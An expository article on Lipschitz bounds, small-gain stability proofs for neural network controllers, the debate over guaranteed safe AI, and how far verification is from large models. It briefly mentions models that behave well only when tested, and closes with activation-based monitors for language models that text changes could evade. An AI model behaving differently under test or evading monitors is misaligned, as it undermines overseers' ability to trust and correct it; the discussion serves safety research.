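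This is called a small-gain argument. For systems with several state variables, the 2026 paper by Wang and colleagues measures the difference by V(d) = dᵀPd, where P is a symmetric matrix with only positive eigenvalues. If v is the resulting change in the network's output, the simplest version of their condition is

V(next difference) − V(d) + ‖d‖² − ‖v‖²/L² < 0

for all d and v that are not both zero. Because ‖v‖ is at most L‖d‖, the last two terms add up to at least zero. V must therefore fall at every step, and the two runs converge. Finding P is a semidefinite program whose size does not depend on the network's depth.

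A Lipschitz constant doesn't depend on the direction in which the output changes, so a helpful controller and a harmful one can have the same constant. Suppose the next state is 1.2x + f(x), so x grows without the network. The controller f(x) = −0.5x stabilizes the system and f(x) = 0.5x makes x grow faster, but both have a constant of 0.5. The zero function satisfies every Lipschitz bound, so a small-gain proof can succeed only if the system is already stable when the network outputs zero.

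A sector bound places the output between two multiples of the input, so it does include direction. If f(x) lies between −0.6x and −0.4x, the next state lies between 0.6x and 0.8x, which proves stability. *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2025) computes such bounds layer by layer for a limited region of states and uses them to estimate the set of starting states from which the system returns to equilibrium. The method is for systems whose state variables never become negative.

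### A spacecraft docking example

Wang and colleagues apply their method to a simulated 12-kilogram spacecraft approaching another. The state consists of two position coordinates and two velocities. A standard linear controller already stabilizes the motion, and a network with two hidden layers of 256 units adds a correction to the thrust. The proof covers thrust errors of up to 5% above or below the commanded value along each axis.

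The specification limits sensitivity to disturbances, which is measured by comparing two runs that start in the same state but experience different disturbing forces. The gain is the largest possible ratio of the difference in states to the difference in forces, with each difference measured as the square root of the sum of squares over time.

| Method | Certified bound on the gain |
|---|---|
| Semidefinite program for the whole network | 1.15 |
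| New method, which keeps part of the network's structure | 1.23 |
| Small-gain argument with the best Lipschitz bound | 1.79 |
| Small-gain argument with the loosest Lipschitz bound tested | 2.10 |

Reducing the network to a single Lipschitz constant therefore makes the certified sensitivity at least 56% higher, but this simpler description scales better. In tests on synthetic systems, the full program ran out of memory at 80 layers of 50 units, while the small-gain argument and the new method both handled 5,000 layers on a laptop. For one of these systems, the best bound at that depth was 7.61 with the small-gain argument and 6.92 with the new method.

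None of these bounds guarantees that the spacecraft docks. Without disturbances, any two runs approach each other, but they may not approach the docking port, because the network's biases can shift the point where the spacecraft comes to rest. The spacecraft may also never come to rest. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the next state is (0.5 + β)x + b, where x is the current state and β alternates between 0.1 and 0.2. With b = 1, every run ends up alternating between about 2.76 and 2.93.

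### Why a smooth network can still be unsafe

In the docking example, a network that always outputs zero would, like any constant function, have a Lipschitz constant of 0. This is the best possible bound, but the network would contribute nothing. Similarly, a classifier's prediction can be certified as robust even when it is wrong.

A small distance between two inputs is also an unreliable sign that they have the same meaning, in images as well as text. Brightening every pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.1 is a Euclidean change of 2.8 and leaves the digit the same. Turning seven black pixels white is a change of only 2.65, but it can be enough to close the gap that separates a 5 from a 6. A classifier certified at a radius of 2.8 around that 5 would therefore have to misclassify the new 6 as a 5.

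Controllers have the same problem when the right action changes abruptly. Suppose a safety valve should be shut at pressures up to 10 bar and fully open from 10.1 bar. If 0 means shut and 1 means fully open, the controller's output needs a slope of at least 10 per bar. With a Lipschitz limit of 1 per bar, the pressure must rise by at least 1 bar for the valve to open fully, so the valve starts opening too early or finishes too late. A classifier can still switch class at an exact point, however smooth its scores are.

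A Lipschitz bound also gives no information about a model's goals. It limits how much the model's outputs can differ between similar inputs, so a model that consistently pursues a harmful aim can satisfy it. Dalrymple and colleagues worry about models that recognize when they are being tested and behave well only then. A bound limits how differently a model can behave on a test and on a nearby real input, but real inputs usually differ from tests by far more than any certified radius.

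### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of safety-critical AI to provide quantitative guarantees, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants must. They compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

Their proposal has three parts. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the model. The docking proof has all three on a small scale, with the equations of motion as the world model, the limit on the gain as the specification and the semidefinite program as the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that safety usually depends on outcomes,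 but a Lipschitz bound alone has no world model, so it can only relate inputs to outputs.

They acknowledge that accurate world models, precise specifications and large-scale verification are all difficult. They also expect AI to help with each of them.

### The sceptics' case

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that such proofs apply to a simplified model and not to the world. He notes that the guarantee for the Perseverance Mars lander covered the internal correctness of its software, but not the physical landing or a defective transistor.

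*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by a co-author of the original proposal, argues that a model can be reliable without being exact. For example, a claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody can predict the temperature. Similarly, the 5% allowance for thrust in the docking proof covers every error within that range, but not a thruster that jams.

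Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that a world model only moves the problem, since someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He also says that even a "very small" model of a few billion parameters is far too large to verify, and that proofs are irrelevant if they treat floating-point numbers as real numbers.

Lipschitz results partly address his last two objections. The image classifier LipNeXt has a global bound at two billion parameters, and certifiers for small networks can account for rounding. But neither result extends to existing language models.

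Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits are fundamental, and reports a proof that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. That proof alone does not settle the matter, because computing an exact Lipschitz constant is also NP-hard, yet approximate upper bounds can be useful. Specifying what counts as harm is the harder problem, and Lipschitz bounds do not help with it.

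Dickson does not expect proofs that a chatbot will never misinform, and the co-author agrees in a reply that natural language is too open a domain for a formal safety specification. The co-author recommends the approach for electrical grids, supply chains and similar control problems, and describes the aim as containing a powerful system, not changing its goals. They still disagree about how well people can model physical systems, and whether AI will make such modeling much easier before it becomes dangerous.

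The British research agency ARIA has narrowed its plans. Ammann (2026) writes in *Safeguarded AI* that a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely. ARIA's programme has moved £18 million from training AI models to tools for formal modelling and proof, and its first applications are in cybersecurity.

### How far the methods are from present models

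The table compares some of the largest networks for each kind of guarantee with a general-purpose model. Neurons and parameters are different units, since one neuron can have thousands of weights.

| Guarantee | Network | Size | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum safe margin over all images | MNIST classifier, verified with VHAGaR | 2,077 neurons | For some perturbations, the guarantee covers almost no real digits |
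| Largest output change over all images | MNIST classifier, verified with the twin-network encoding | 5,824 hidden neurons | The bound is up to three times the largest change found |
| Stability in a feedback loop | Synthetic network of Wang and colleagues | 250,000 neurons, about 12.5 million weights | Only 50 neurons per layer |
| Lipschitz bound by construction | LipNeXt | 2 billion parameters | Verified robust accuracy of 41% on ImageNet at a small radius |
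| Lipschitz bound enforced in a transformer | Language model of Newhouse and colleagues | 145 million parameters | A bound of 10 almost halves accuracy; near-normal accuracy needs a bound above 10¹⁰⁰ |
| No useful global bound | Kimi K2, an open-weight language model from 2025 | About 1 trillion parameters | – |

Certifying a general-purpose language model would be hard partly because of size, since Kimi K2 has about 500 times as many parameters as LipNeXt. These models also depend on attention, which LipNeXt avoids. Direct verification is further behind, and the largest networks it has handled have only thousands of neurons.

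Some training methods that scale better do not produce a certificate by themselves. ul Abdeen and colleagues trained networks under a global Lipschitz limit on datasets as large as ImageNet. To save memory, their scalable version checks the matrix condition only on random low-dimensional subspaces. A matrix can satisfy the condition on those subspaces but violate it elsewhere, so certifying the trained network requires a separate check.

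### Using bounds inside a larger system

These guarantees suit small networks that read physical sensors, because the distance between two inputs has a clear physical meaning. If the readings are off by at most 0.1 and the Lipschitz bound is 2, sensor error shifts the output by at most 0.2. Engineers can add this figure to the system's other errors, as in the simulated car whose network estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead.

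Lipschitz bounds can also help check other proofs. Ammann proposes training neural networks to act as certificates for systems such as power grids. One kind of certificate is a Lyapunov function, which must fall at every step, like V in the docking proof. Suppose a computer finds that such a function falls by at least 0.05 in one step from every point of a grid, and no state is more than 0.01 from a grid point. If the size of the fall has a Lipschitz bound of 4, it can differ by at most 0.04 between a state and the nearest grid point, so the function falls by at least 0.01 from every state. With 100 grid points per variable, four state variables already require 100 million checks, so this method doesn't work for inputs with far more variables, such as images.

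Robustness tools can also help explain predictions. Izza and Marques-Silva are sceptical of robustness as a safety property, but they value these tools for finding the smallest set of features that guarantees a prediction. For example, the network relu(2x1 − 1) − relu(−2x1 − 1) + 2 relu(x2) assigns the input (1, 1) to class A because the output is positive. If x1 stays at 1, the output is at least 1 for every x2, so x1 alone guarantees the class. Fixing x2 at 1 does not guarantee it, because the output is no longer positive once x1 falls to −1.5.

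The following uses are proposals that nobody appears to have demonstrated:

- **Alarms for a wrong world model.** Ammann proposes checking at run time whether observations fit the model. The docking gain could supply a threshold. If disturbances and thruster errors together total at most 0.1, the real run can differ from an undisturbed simulation by at most 0.115. A larger difference would show that some assumption has failed.
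- **Switching to a backup controller.** *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design in which a complex controller runs only while a simpler one could still bring the system back to safety. A Lipschitz bound could limit how much a measurement error changes the complex controller's next action.
- **Monitors for language models.** A small classifier could read a language model's internal activations and raise an alarm. With a Lipschitz constant of 1, small changes to the activations could not silence a confident alarm. But an attacker changes the text, and without a useful bound on the language model, a small change to the text could move the activations a long way.
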